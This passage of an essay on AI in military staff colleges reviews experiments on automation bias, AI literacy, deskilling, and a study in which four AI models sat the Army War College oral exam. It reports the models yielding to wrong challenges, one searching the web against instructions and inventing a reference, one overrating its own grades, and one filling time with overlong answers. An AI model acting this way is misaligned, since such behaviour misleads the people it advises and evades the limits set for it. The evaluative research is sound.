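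A single early failure therefore made students check the aid more thoroughly, which a warning had not done. Its effect on their checking also seems to have lasted longer than its effect on their trust. In the groups that worked longest, trust slowly recovered as the aid gave more correct diagnoses. Yet students who had seen it fail kept checking, and looked at 97 percent of the relevant readings, compared with 92 percent for the others. The experiment lasted at most two hours after that first failure, so it cannot show how long the habit would last in a headquarters.

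Checking did not always help. Five of the eleven students who followed the wrong diagnosis had looked at every reading they needed to refute it, and four of those five could not correctly recall what they had seen. An instructor who checked only that students had opened the right documents would have passed all five.

The effect can also be limited to the first failure after training. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), ran a smaller experiment with 24 students, one of whom they later excluded. During training, half the students used an aid that failed to raise the alarm for two faults out of ten, while the others were only warned that failures might occur. When the aid later missed a fault for the first time, 80 percent of the warned students missed it too, compared with 18 percent of those who had experienced failures in training. The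 groups performed about equally at the second miss, because the warned students had by then experienced a failure themselves.

Then the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, a kind of failure neither group had seen. About three quarters of the students followed it, with no real difference between the groups. An earlier experiment in the same laboratory had found the reverse: students who saw wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more carefully but did not watch the system more closely while the alarm was silent. Bahner and colleagues concluded that training should include failures of every function the automation performs.

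Wilcox and Metcalf similarly advise planners to "break models in training" before using them in operations, and to watch the models fail in real time. The Berlin results give this advice qualified support. An officer who has watched an AI planning tool guess a movement time, as Donovan did in the Army War College's wargames, will probably check movement times. She may still not notice that the tool has left out the risk of disease or the option of a siege. Wilcox and Metcalf prefer broad principles to checklists because the technology changes so fast. But if experience of one failure doesn't carry over to another, a short, regularly revised list of failure types may help more than broad principles.

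A session spent breaking the planner could also teach officers to expect too many errors. When half the recommendations are flawed, as in the top row of the table, even rejecting at random improves the result. Officers who practised only on such material could learn a habit that makes them lose 17.5 sound plans in a hundred when the planner is right 95 percent of the time. After breaking a model, students should also work through its ordinary output, most of it sound, and be penalised in the exercise for rejecting good advice.

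A more pessimistic review by Parasuraman and Manzey, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found automation bias in both novices and experts and concluded that training or instructions cannot prevent it. The Berlin figures fit that conclusion if "prevent" means eliminate, since two students who had already seen the aid fail still followed it. A staff college would welcome a fall from 20 percent to 5, but the groups were small, the readings gave a definite answer, and the students had first mastered the task without the aid.

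### Deciding before seeing the advice

Wilcox and Metcalf also want officers to think about a problem before "running it by" the AI. The nearest test of this is *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), an experiment with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI gave suggestions with explanations and was wrong about the ingredient in a quarter of the questions.

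Some participants saw the AI's suggestion at once. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think. One made them answer before they saw the suggestion and then let them revise, another made them wait thirty seconds for it, and the third showed it only if they clicked a button. When the AI was wrong about the ingredient, people who saw its suggestion at once followed it 64 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for people using the other designs. The effect is modest, with a standardised difference of 0.36 (psychologists conventionally call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium).

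The thinking designs did not improve performance across all the questions. Participants made the best overall choice 33 percent of the time with them and 35 percent without, a difference chance could easily explain. When scored only on picking the ingredient, they got 57 percent with the designs and 56 percent without. The gain on questions where the AI was wrong would alone have raised the ingredient score by nearly five points, so participants must have lost most of that gain on questions where the AI was right. In the terms used above, d rose and f apparently rose too.

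Even with the thinking designs, people did worse than those without AI on questions the AI got wrong. They picked the right ingredient in 27 percent of those questions, compared with 8 percent for people who saw the advice at once and 49 percent for people who had no AI. Over all the questions, though, having the AI roughly doubled the rate of best choices from the 17 percent people achieved without it, so removing it would have ended the over-reliance but made the meals much worse.

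The experiment only partly supports thinking first, because the three designs did not differ significantly from one another. Committing to an answer may work no better than a pause. A written estimate also helps a college because instructors can compare it with the final plan and see whether the AI changed an officer's mind for better or worse. Buçinca and colleagues also cite medical research in which prompts at the moment of decision improved diagnosis more than teaching doctors about bias did. For a staff, that would mean putting the pause into the planning procedure as well as the syllabus.

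Students may not enjoy being made to question an AI's recommendations. Participants who liked and trusted the AI more tended to do worse when it was wrong. Designs that made people think before accepting its advice also helped most among those who enjoy hard mental work, and even a demanding ten-month course may not change how much students enjoy such work. Colleges that judge a course by asking students whether they liked working with an AI planner could therefore favor the version that teaches them least.

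### Short courses about AI

Explaining how AI works is much easier than building failures into an exercise, but it may not help people tell right recommendations from wrong ones. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, gave a randomly chosen group of Estonian high school seniors a text on how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it properly. All the students then solved maths puzzles with recommendations from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. They adopted the wrong ones 52.1 percent of the time, and the text did not significantly reduce this. According to a summary published by the University of Warwick, students who had read the text were also more likely to ignore correct advice.

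That is close to the worst outcome in the formula, because f rises while d stays the same. The students were teenagers who had read one short text, so the result is weak evidence about a 48-hour elective for majors. But it is evidence that an opening lecture on hallucination won't be enough.

Practice seems to work better than reading. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) studied 116 French pupils aged 13 to 15. In a two-hour workshop, 76 of them predicted whether a prompt would get a good answer, tried it, judged the result and revised the prompt. Two days later, all the pupils solved six science problems with an AI chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out important information.

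Pupils who took the workshop accepted 51.5 percent of the poor prompts, compared with 66.7 percent for the others. They also accepted slightly fewer of the good prompts, 74.4 percent compared with 79.2, but that difference could easily be due to chance. After accepting a poor prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for the others, a large effect (0.80 on the same scale). They were better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct, and their final scores were modestly higher.

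The workshop group was only slightly better than the control group at telling poor prompts from good ones. It rejected poor prompts 1.9 times as often as good ones, compared with 1.6 times for the control group, and the results are consistent with the workshop merely making pupils more willing to reject any prompt. The school also assigned whole classes to the workshop by timetable, so the groups may have differed from the start. The follow-up questions are more encouraging for staff work, because a pupil who asks for more keeps whatever was useful in the first answer instead of rejecting all of it.

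The pupils' questionnaire answers about their own thinking and their attitudes to AI did not reliably predict how they handled the chatbot. A college that wants to know whether its officers can tell good AI recommendations from bad ones will have to watch them judge some.

### What subject knowledge adds

People who know a subject are generally better at resisting bad advice about it. *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025) found that undergraduates who knew more about programming were better at accepting helpful AI recommendations and rejecting misleading ones on programming problems. The correlation was moderate (0.37), and it was almost exactly the same for enjoyment of hard thinking. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), experienced tutors and members of the public made decisions about tutoring. When the AI's label was wrong, the tutors were wrong 66 percent of the time and the public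 75.5 percent. The two groups did not differ significantly without AI, so the tutors' advantage may have come as much from confidence in their own judgment as from knowledge.

Wrong recommendations from a machine can mislead even very experienced people. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the medical review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8 percent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists fell from 82.3 percent to 45.5 percent.

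When the AI was wrong, experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, which supports Woessner's case for mastery. But more than half of the experienced radiologists' ratings of those images were still wrong, and few colonels know campaign planning as well as a senior radiologist knows mammograms. The AI's suggestions were false in nearly a third of the study's cases, a rate radiologists rarely see in practice, so the figures probably don't carry over directly to hospitals or headquarters.

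Recommendations are also harder to check in staff work. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that users defer more to an AI when its output is harder to verify independently. If that holds for officers, they will defer most on the questions where, according to the formula, they are least likely to replace the recommendation with a sound one.

Wilcox and Metcalf advise that whenever AI begins to erode officers' grasp of the plan, they should stop and work without it until they understand the problem again. But this erosion is hard to notice in time. The undergraduates in the programming study had some awareness of their own over-reliance, but the correlation between their beliefs and their behavior was only 0.355. The Berlin students who looked at the readings without taking them in presumably didn't sense a problem. A colleague's question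 would be a more dependable signal than self-awareness. If the operations officer cannot explain without the screen why the main force is landing in the east, it is time to work without AI.

### Questioning a model that gives way

Officers who doubt a recommendation will naturally challenge the AI planner about it. How much they learn depends on whether the planner withdraws flawed recommendations more often than sound ones. Suppose 80 of its 100 recommendations are sound, and when challenged it withdraws nine in ten regardless of quality. It will withdraw 72 sound recommendations and 18 flawed ones, so 80 percent of those withdrawn will be sound, the same share as in the original 100. An officer who took each withdrawal as proof of an error would feel she had been rigorous but would discard four good plans for every bad one.

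ChatGPT's retreat in Woessner's argument about the Geneva Convention was uninformative in this way. The objection may still be valuable. If an officer says that the eastern beach floods at high tide and a tide table confirms it, she has found an error, but the evidence is the table, and the planner's apology adds none. A college could test how far to trust its own planner's concessions by having students challenge it on problems with known answers, objecting as firmly to right answers as to wrong ones.

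In conversation, a model can also repeat an officer's own mistakes in its advice. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026), 60 adults with little experience of chatbots ranked items by their usefulness in survival scenarios, first alone and then again after discussing the problem with GPT-4o. The more wrong items people had in their first ranking, the more wrong items appeared in the model's advice. When the model repeated a larger share of a person's errors, both its advice and the person's final ranking were worse.

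Everyone then watched a video that mentioned that models tend to agree with users. Next, 32 participants learned specific defences, such as leaving their own assumptions out of the prompt, asking for criticism and demanding evidence, while the other 28 received general advice on writing prompts. The specific training made the model much less likely to put a participant's wrong item at the same place in its own ranking, but it did not reduce the overall share of errors that the model repeated or improve the final rankings.

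The researchers point out that a model can repeat a user's mistaken idea even if it has no tendency to please users, because text already in a conversation makes similar text more likely to follow. An officer who told the AI planner that she expected the enemy reserve to arrive in ten hours might get a well-argued case for ten hours and mistake it for independent confirmation.

This complicates the advice to think first. Participants in this experiment did form a view before they consulted the model, but for many of them the model repeated that view and so gave it added authority. An officer should still write down her own estimate, but she should do it on paper and ask the planner for its estimate without mentioning hers. If she wants the planner to criticise her plan, she can ask for that afterwards in a fresh session. Koyuturk and colleagues have not yet analysed which of the defences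 their participants used, so nobody knows whether keeping the two estimates apart would have improved the rankings. It would at least make agreement between the officer and the planner some evidence that the estimate was sound.

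## Whether using AI weakens independent judgment

Officers benefit from keeping their own estimates separate from the AI planner's only if they can still make good ones. Woessner fears that students who rely on AI will never develop that ability, while Lacey expects AI to strengthen it. The best experiments tested school pupils, undergraduates and doctors, so staff colleges have to work out how much of the evidence applies to majors.

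### What independent judgment consists of

To judge a plan independently, an officer needs knowledge to test claims against, such as roughly how much weight an old pier can bear. She also needs practice in framing a problem, or working out what it is before solving it. For example, a staff told to reopen the port might realise that the commander mainly needs supplies ashore by Friday, and that a beach would do. And she must be willing to hold her view under pressure, when the general likes the eastern landing, the planner recommends it and everyone is tired.

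In *AI and Critical Thinking*, the defence scholar Frank Hoffman (2026) describes critical thinking as a deliberate process of exploring the evidence and exposing the assumptions and biases that may influence a judgment. He also wants officers to be open to new ideas, which can conflict with holding firm to their own judgment. Holding firm can also lead to mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a randomised trial of open-ended medical diagnosis in which physicians scored 76 percent with access to GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, although the model alone scored 92 percent. Some physicians with access may have stuck to a diagnosis they should have dropped, or asked the model poor questions.

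An officer can lack any of these abilities because she never acquired it or because she has lost it. Lacey points out that his students are about forty and can already reason, which fairly answers the worry about never acquiring basic skills. He adds in Small Wars Journal that almost all of them "have been living without AI their entire careers". But this doesn't show that they will keep those skills, because people can lose skills they stop using. It also doesn't show that they will acquire skills that are new to them, such as planning a joint campaign.

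### Practising mathematics with a chatbot

The strongest evidence that AI can get in the way of learning comes from a high school in Turkey. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which nearly a thousand pupils got different kinds of help with mathematics. The pupils were in grades 9 to 11, and the researchers preregistered their plan and assigned the groups at random, according to Tech & Learning's *High School Math Students Used a GPT-4 AI Tutor. They Did Worse*. After a lesson from their teacher, one group practised with GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but drew on teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers. A control group had no AI. All the pupils then took a test without AI.

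During practice, pupils using GPT Base scored 48 percent higher than the control group, and those using GPT Tutor scored 127 percent higher. On the test, pupils who had practised with GPT Base scored 17 percent lower than the control group. If the control group had averaged 60 out of 100 on the test, the GPT Base group would have averaged about 50. Bastani and colleagues think pupils had used the chatbot as a "crutch".

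GPT Tutor largely removed the harm, but KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* points out that its users only matched the control group on the test. Their marks more than doubled during practice, so a teacher watching them would have expected much better test results. Instructors could likewise overestimate student staffs that produce excellent plans with an AI planner.

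The pupils were teenagers, and the tutors covered only about 15 percent of their curriculum. The tutors also ran on GPT-4, which is now old. A newer model would make fewer mistakes, but students might then be more tempted to rely on it. Lacey's classroom, where students use AI as they like, resembles GPT Base more than GPT Tutor, although his questioning in small groups gives officers a reason to understand what they hand in.

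### What the Harvard study measured

Lacey draws the opposite conclusion from an experiment in a Harvard physics course. He writes that, compared with students taught by professors, students with AI tutors absorbed the material in half the time and retained twice as much "in later testing". This is his best evidence from higher education, but he gets some of it wrong.

*AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin et al., 2025) reports a study of 194 undergraduates in two groups. Each group had one lesson with an AI tutor and one in class. The claim about doubling comes from the preprint, whose abstract says students learned "more than twice as much in less time" with the tutor. The published paper's abstract is more cautious, saying "significantly more in less time", and neither abstract says that students took half the time.

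The claim about retention is a more serious mistake. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) notes that the higher gains were immediate, and a test at the end of a lesson can't show what students will remember a month later. "Twice as much" is also hard to interpret, since it depends on how little the other group learned. In a conference abstract, Miller and Kestin report a gain of nearly a standard deviation. In a typical class, that would lift an average student above roughly four fifths of those taught without the tutor, which is still a very good result for a single lesson.

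The comparison was also demanding because students in Kestin's classes work through problems together and get feedback rather than listen to lectures. He gave the tutor the same activities and feedback notes. The Hechinger Report adds that the tutor had instructions to make students try a problem before it revealed the answer, and that the Harvard researchers think unguided ChatGPT lets students finish assignments without thinking critically. So the experiment supports using a carefully designed tutor and is good evidence for Lacey's proposed two-hour AI lessons, but not for letting officers use any chatbot for everything. Lacey also uses Kestin's results to argue for fewer teachers, though Kestin told a reporter that he doesn't mean AI should replace professors.

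The Turkish and Harvard results are compatible. At Harvard the AI tutor taught new material, while in Turkey a teacher had already taught the lesson and the chatbot helped with practice. People can learn a great deal from a good explanation but very little when someone else does their exercises. A staff college could use AI to explain the joint planning process and still have students do their first mission analysis without it.

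### Writing about an unfamiliar topic

Officers at staff and war colleges mostly read and write. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports the experiment closest to their coursework. The researchers randomly assigned undergraduates to work with or without ordinary AI tools while they studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay about it under supervision. All the students then took tests without AI, immediately and again a week later.

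Students with access to AI scored higher on the immediate test and kept a smaller advantage a week later. They spent less time writing and more time reading and looking things up, and they enjoyed the work more. Their tools had none of the safeguards built into GPT Tutor. These results support Lacey's argument that AI helps students build knowledge faster.

However, the gains lasted for students who used AI as a tutor and faded for those who had it write for them. If students chose how to use AI, this difference is weaker evidence than the overall result, because those who had AI write for them may have been less interested to begin with. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) cites surveys of science and engineering students in which 46 percent used AI as a shortcut to answers and 54 percent used it to support their own reasoning. Officers may be more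 conscientious than these students, but they are also busier, which could lead them to take the same shortcut.

The tests measured what students knew about the topic. A student who writes less and reads more may remember more facts a week later but miss practice in deciding what the essay should argue, which for an officer is similar to framing a military problem. One timed session couldn't show whether that skill weakens over a year, so the study doesn't test Woessner's main reason for making officers write alone.

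Hoffman cites a 2025 survey by Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, which he says found that AI leads to "diminished critical reflection". In the survey, Lee and colleagues asked knowledge workers about their own use of AI, but people are poor judges of how hard they think. Even if someone does think less about a routine email because a tool writes it well, they haven't necessarily become worse at thinking.

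Hoffman also mentions a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which he calls limited and inconclusive. According to Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, the study found that people who wrote essays with ChatGPT had the lowest neural engagement, measured by electrodes on the scalp. That is to be expected, since ChatGPT was doing part of the work, and it doesn't by itself show that someone will write worse alone afterwards.

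### Experienced doctors after three months with AI

To study the loss of a skill, researchers need people who already have it and a way to measure how well they perform without help. Colonoscopy provides both. An AI system can mark suspicious growths on the doctor's screen during the examination. A common measure of skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

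*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021, then used it on some days but not others. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 28 years of experience. In the three months before AI was introduced, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4 percent. In the three months after, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 examinations done without AI, or 22.4 percent. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

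If AI caused this, it weakens the argument from experience, since these doctors had far more practice at their task than most colonels have at planning campaigns. But the centres also became busier after Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed them to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and the researchers had no record of how long each inspection took. Zhou, a gastroenterologist at Stanford, thinks this could have affected the result considerably.

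In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, which was still below their unassisted rate before AI arrived. Once the researchers adjust for differences between patients, that gap may be due to chance. If the gap is real, either the doctors had lost so much skill that AI couldn't make up for it, or something else, such as the workload, had lowered detection on all days. The centres with the highest initial rates had the largest falls, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that unusually high rates tend to fall back anyway.

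A newer Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They used a slightly different measure, which was the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

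| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

None of the differences between the first and last columns was statistically significant. Three of the experienced doctors did better at the end than at the start, and three did worse. The inexperienced doctors improved while they had AI, but after adjustment for their patients there was no clear sign that they had learned anything lasting from it. Their results are harder to assess because three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. They had also gained well over a year of practice by then, which could hide some loss of skill.

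Pedersen and colleagues suggest why their result differs from the Polish one. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unassisted work, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Any decline may therefore be temporary and disappear once people get used to working alone again. This is less reassuring for a headquarters that loses its AI planner to jamming in the middle of a campaign than for a hospital that plans to give up AI, because the headquarters staff, like the Polish doctors, would still be in the habit of using the tool.

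The Polish result would also be a problem for Woessner's checkpoints if AI did cause the fall. In the second period the doctors did almost half of their examinations without AI, far more unaided work than the checkpoints would require, and their detection rate still fell. Perhaps they had come to rely on the marks on the screen and paid less attention when there were none. In that case, officers would need to practise staying attentive without the tool, and a few days of unaided work each term might not be enough.

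Some evidence about beginners is encouraging. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared endoscopists trained with AI to others trained conventionally. They report that training with AI improved later colonoscopies, but the study included only six endoscopists. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' detection without AI did not decline after they began using it. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas learned faster, while weaker ones showed no significant change. Ordinary practice over the three years could account for some of these results.

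### Officers who grew up with AI

Hoffman argues that if today's undergraduates use generative AI extensively, future officers may receive their commissions "with less developed critical thinking skills". Over the next decade, the forces would take in more new officers who are less able to challenge an AI system's output. He expects AI to produce "flabby thinking", but doesn't think it will rewire anyone's brain.

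His argument assumes that students use AI in ways that weaken their thinking, and that the weakness lasts into their careers. The Turkish results support the first assumption for students who let a chatbot do their exercises, while Contractor and Reyes found that ordinary access to AI could also help undergraduates learn. There is much less evidence for the second assumption. A lieutenant spends years writing orders, briefing commanders and explaining delays, and may learn in a battalion what he missed at university, although he may use AI for that work too.

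Still, Hoffman has found a limit to Lacey's argument. Lacey's students are about forty in 2025, so he can say that they learned to reason before chatbots existed. Officers who graduated from university in 2026 will begin to reach staff college in the second half of the 2030s, when the colleges won't be able to assume that every student has learned to write an argument without AI. A policy of unrestricted use could be a mistake for these officers even if it is harmless for today's colonels.

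Hoffman expects AI to improve judgment in one respect. Armed forces are hierarchical, and officers who share a background may defer to rank and think alike. He suggests that a good language model could act as a red team, a group whose job is to find flaws in a plan. A captain who would never tell a general that his landing is a bad idea might at least show him the model's objections. That would help the staff, but the captain would still be relying on the model as an authority. His willingness to hold his own view would be tested only when the model's output supported the general's plan.

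### Why a plan is harder to check than a sum

Woessner's comparison with arithmetic and calculators is natural, but a calculator's answer follows a fixed rule, so anyone who doubts that 17 times 24 is 408 can check it on paper. No such rule determines the best way to take the port. Two good staffs may disagree, and even the war may not show which was right, because nobody sees how the other plan would have gone.

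Woessner's comparison works well for some staff work, because some of it does resemble arithmetic. A column covering 240 kilometres at 20 kilometres an hour needs 12 hours without halts, and an officer who can do the division will notice if the planner's answer is six. The comparison also suggests that colleges needn't protect every skill. Few people regret being slow at long division, and officers could probably forget how to format an annex without harming their judgment.

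The comparison works less well for his own example, regressions worked out by hand. A regression estimates how one quantity changes with others, and software almost never gets the calculation wrong. Analysts more often go wrong by leaving out a variable that matters, and working out slopes by hand doesn't teach them to notice the omission. Similarly, officers can practise every step of mission analysis without AI and never ask whether the mission makes sense. Unaided practice will improve framing only if instructors set problems that require framing, such as an order that contradicts the commander's stated aim.

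The lack of a fixed rule strengthens Woessner's case in another way. A person who has forgotten arithmetic can check one calculator against another. But an officer who doubts a plan has to rely largely on judgment, her own or a colleague's, so losing it would leave her without the main way to check the AI.

The absence of such a rule also limits what the experiments can show about planning. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a trial in British mathematics classrooms, raises the question of whether its results would hold in other subjects, since mathematics lessons often use problems with verifiable answers. The Turkish and Harvard experiments also depend on such problems, and the presence of an adenoma can likewise be verified.

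### What carries over to majors and colonels

The finding most likely to apply to officers is that people can do much better with AI during practice and learn nothing extra from it, because it concerns how people learn something new, and campaign planning is new to most majors. Officers may use AI more sensibly than teenagers, because they have studied for professional courses before and know that copying an answer teaches them little. Their loss could well be smaller than 17 percent, but experience alone is a poor reason to expect none.

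AI tutoring probably helps officers too, at least in subjects with settled content. An officer who is far behind can ask basic questions without embarrassment in front of the class. The Harvard tutor made students attempt an answer first, and a college could build its own tutor to do the same.

The size of any deskilling among doctors can't be used to predict its size among military planners. Spotting a growth on a screen takes a few minutes of attention, while planning takes days and involves many people. Doctors also do hundreds of similar examinations a year, but an officer may help write only a few campaign plans in a career. Officers therefore have fewer chances both to lose the skill by relying on AI and to maintain it through practice. Nobody has a measure for planners, equivalent to a doctor's detection rate, that would show the skill declining.

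None of these experiments measured whether months of working with AI made people worse at framing an open problem or quicker to give up their views. Lacey could be right that officers learn more with AI, and Woessner could also be right that they become less willing to contradict it. An officer might graduate knowing more about the Pacific than officers in any earlier class, but find it harder to tell a general that a landing will fail when the AI planner disagrees with her.

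## What examinations measure when AI can pass them

Officers on a ten-month course have little spare time, so they practise what the college will grade. If it grades polished plans, they will learn to produce them, using AI where they can. Few will practise challenging a flawed recommendation if they are never graded on it, even if the syllabus includes it. The Army War College's oral examination shows how strong this effect can be. It counts for less than a tenth of the final grade, yet most students find preparing for it emotional, and they report that it ties their courses together. In early 2026 the college gave the same examination to four commercial AI models, and all of them passed.

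### The Army War College oral examination

*Can AI Pass the US Army War College?* (Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton, 2026) describes the examination and the experiment. Students take the examination in person and without books when they finish their core courses. Examiners who have never taught the student choose three questions from a list of 12 that all students see in advance. For each question, the student makes a few notes, answers for five minutes, and then takes ten minutes of follow-up questions on whatever the examiners like. Answers must draw on at least two courses and use historical or current examples.

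The examiners grade students on strategic thinking, communication, and how well they integrate ideas from different courses. A student needs a B or higher in each to pass. One who fails tries again with different examiners, and a second failure goes to an academic review board.

Since the 12 questions are known, a student could memorize 12 opening answers drafted by AI. These would cover only a third of the questioning, so the examination depends heavily on how the examiners use the rest.

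### Four models and three panels

The MilBench experiment ran from February to March 2026. Three faculty panels examined ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.2 in spoken conversation. The eight examiners were volunteers who knew they were grading AI and had an average of 3.3 years' experience with this examination. Each model got the same opening prompt, which described the conditions students face, but no syllabus, readings or other course material, though much of what the college teaches, such as deterrence theory and published doctrine, was presumably in the models' training text.

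The panels asked two or three questions from that year's list and followed up as they would with a student. Sessions lasted between 15 minutes and an hour. Boyce and colleagues converted the letter grades to the college's scale, on which an A-plus is 4.333 and a B is 3.

| Model | Mean grade | Lowest and highest | Number of category scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.98 (A) | 3.33–4.33 | 16 |
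| ChatGPT 5.2 | 3.38 (B+) | 2.67–3.67 | 15 |
| Grok 4.2 | 3.38 (B+) | 3.00–3.67 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 3.28 (B+) | 3.00–3.67 | 13 |

The claim that all four passed depends on combining the three categories, which gave overall grades from B to A. ChatGPT's lowest category score was 2.67, a B-minus, and a student who got a B-minus from a panel in any one category would have had to retake the examination.

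### How much the grades can show

Boyce and colleagues report that Claude's lead over each of the other models was statistically significant. They calculate that if the models were equal, differences this large would appear in fewer than one in a thousand experiments. But their test treats every category score as independent evidence. The three scores from one session come from the same people listening to the same answers, and an examiner who admires a candidate's strategic thinking will probably like its communication too. If the three scores always moved together, the 57 scores in the table would provide only as much evidence as 19. The counts are also slightly inconsistent, because 13 and 16 aren't multiples of three and the published test uses 58 scores.

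A cruder calculation avoids the problem by counting only which model each panel liked best. Claude came first with all three. If the models were equally good, some model would come first with all three panels by chance one time in sixteen. This calculation ignores the size of Claude's lead, which was 0.60 of a grade point, about twice the usual spread in any one model's scores. Claude probably did better in these sessions, but the evidence is much weaker than the figure of one in a thousand suggests.

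The voice software also affected the grades. Gemini's voice grew garbled after ten or fifteen minutes, and examiners compared it to a student who got tired. The examiners may also have had preferences. Claude happened to name one examiner, Nagl, a co-author of the study, among the thinkers behind American counterinsurgency in Iraq. Another, Metcalf, has argued, together with Wilcox, that such models can't cope with the unprecedented. A third examiner gave grades that averaged in the A range, but in a survey afterwards rated the models between below average and failing.

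Boyce and colleagues suggest that future examiners grade anonymous transcripts. Including transcripts from real students would be better still, because the only comparison with students so far is the examiners' impression. Six of the eight examiners rated the models average or above average compared with graduating students.

### Giving way when challenged

The examiners found many faults. ChatGPT's opening answers lasted only about thirty seconds, and it described an outdated acquisition process as current. It searched the internet against instructions and invented a reference to the college's curriculum. Gemini confused the Army's operating concept with the joint one, and graded itself A, A and A-minus when the panel gave it B, B and B-plus. Grok drifted into clipped lists and a tone that one panel called "flippant and unprofessional".

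All four systems gave way under questioning, which is the most important fault for officers who will work with them. When examiners told Grok that its answers were becoming too operational, it agreed at once. When challenged about a planning error, Claude replied, "Of course. You're right." Neither example proves much, since a candidate who has made a planning error ought to admit it.

*Your Oral Exam Won't Save You* (2026), on Wheaton's blog Sources and Methods, gives better evidence. Wheaton writes that when examiners wrongly challenged something a model had got right, the model almost always agreed with them. He doesn't say how often they tried this, but the same behaviour made ChatGPT's retreat in Woessner's argument about the Geneva Convention so uninformative.

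The models still passed, and the grading criteria help explain why. For strategic thinking, examiners give credit for acknowledging other viewpoints and, at the highest level, for incorporating them when appropriate. No criterion in any of the three categories covers defending a correct answer against a mistaken examiner. A candidate who politely drops a sound view might even look open-minded. Boyce and colleagues note that students sometimes back down too, so some officers may also be passing this way.

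Long answers can also hide weaknesses. Claude's opening answers to one panel ran nine or ten minutes, although students get five. One examiner gave Claude an A-plus in every category. Wheaton, apparently describing the same sessions, calls such an answer a filibuster because it filled a ten-minute exchange and left the faculty no chance to intervene. If he is right, one of the performances examiners admired most was tested less than most others.

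### What a pass implies

None of this means that a student can use AI to pass the real examination, which takes place face to face. An oral examination over video would be easier to cheat on. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside college AI cheating wars* (2026) describes students at the University of California, Los Angeles, who had to take one with their arms crossed or their hands behind their heads so that they couldn't type.

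A pass also means something different for a person than for a model. A colonel who can explain deterrence without notes, with good examples, has almost certainly studied it, and that study may have improved her judgment. A model can give the same explanation without that history, so its grade is weak evidence of how well it would judge a real crisis. The examination may therefore still be a fair test of students, but it mostly rewards knowledge that a staff can now get from a model in seconds. Officers need much of that knowledge to notice the model's mistakes, and the examination doesn't test whether they can use it that way.

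Wheaton reviewed the examiners' questions and found that most checked whether the candidate had mentioned the right theories and actors. One examiner explained, "We're not here to play stump the chump." That approach is reasonable if the aim is to confirm that students have absorbed the course, and DVIDS reports that the oral examination is one of several ways the college judges what students have achieved.

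Wheaton would rather have examiners keep questioning a student until they find the limits of her understanding. They could present an ambiguous situation, add new information halfway through, or ask what she would do if her recommendation failed. His favourite technique is to challenge something the student got right and see whether she defends it. Used alone, this would reward stubbornness, so examiners should also challenge some wrong answers with equal confidence and give credit to students who abandon those and keep the right ones.

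He thinks AI probably couldn't handle an examination of this kind. MilBench doesn't show whether he is right, because most of its questions were different, and developers may eventually train models to stick to their answers when challenged. The better reason to change the questions is that a staff officer has to defend her advice to a sceptical general.

### How common cheating is

Coursework done at home is more vulnerable because AI can take the student's place there. Devine and Graham say that AI cheating in PME is becoming pervasive, but they concede that "empirical evidence is limited" because cheating is difficult to prove. They give no numbers, but several students told them openly that AI had written all or part of their papers or exam answers. Some admitted spending more time on deceiving AI detectors than on writing.

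They also cite Lacey's estimate that well over half of students use AI, and treat it as a sign of rising misconduct. But Lacey was estimating how many used it "at some rudimentary level", and he allowed it in his own classes. Whether a given use is cheating depends on the college, since Marine Corps University permits by default some uses that another school would punish.

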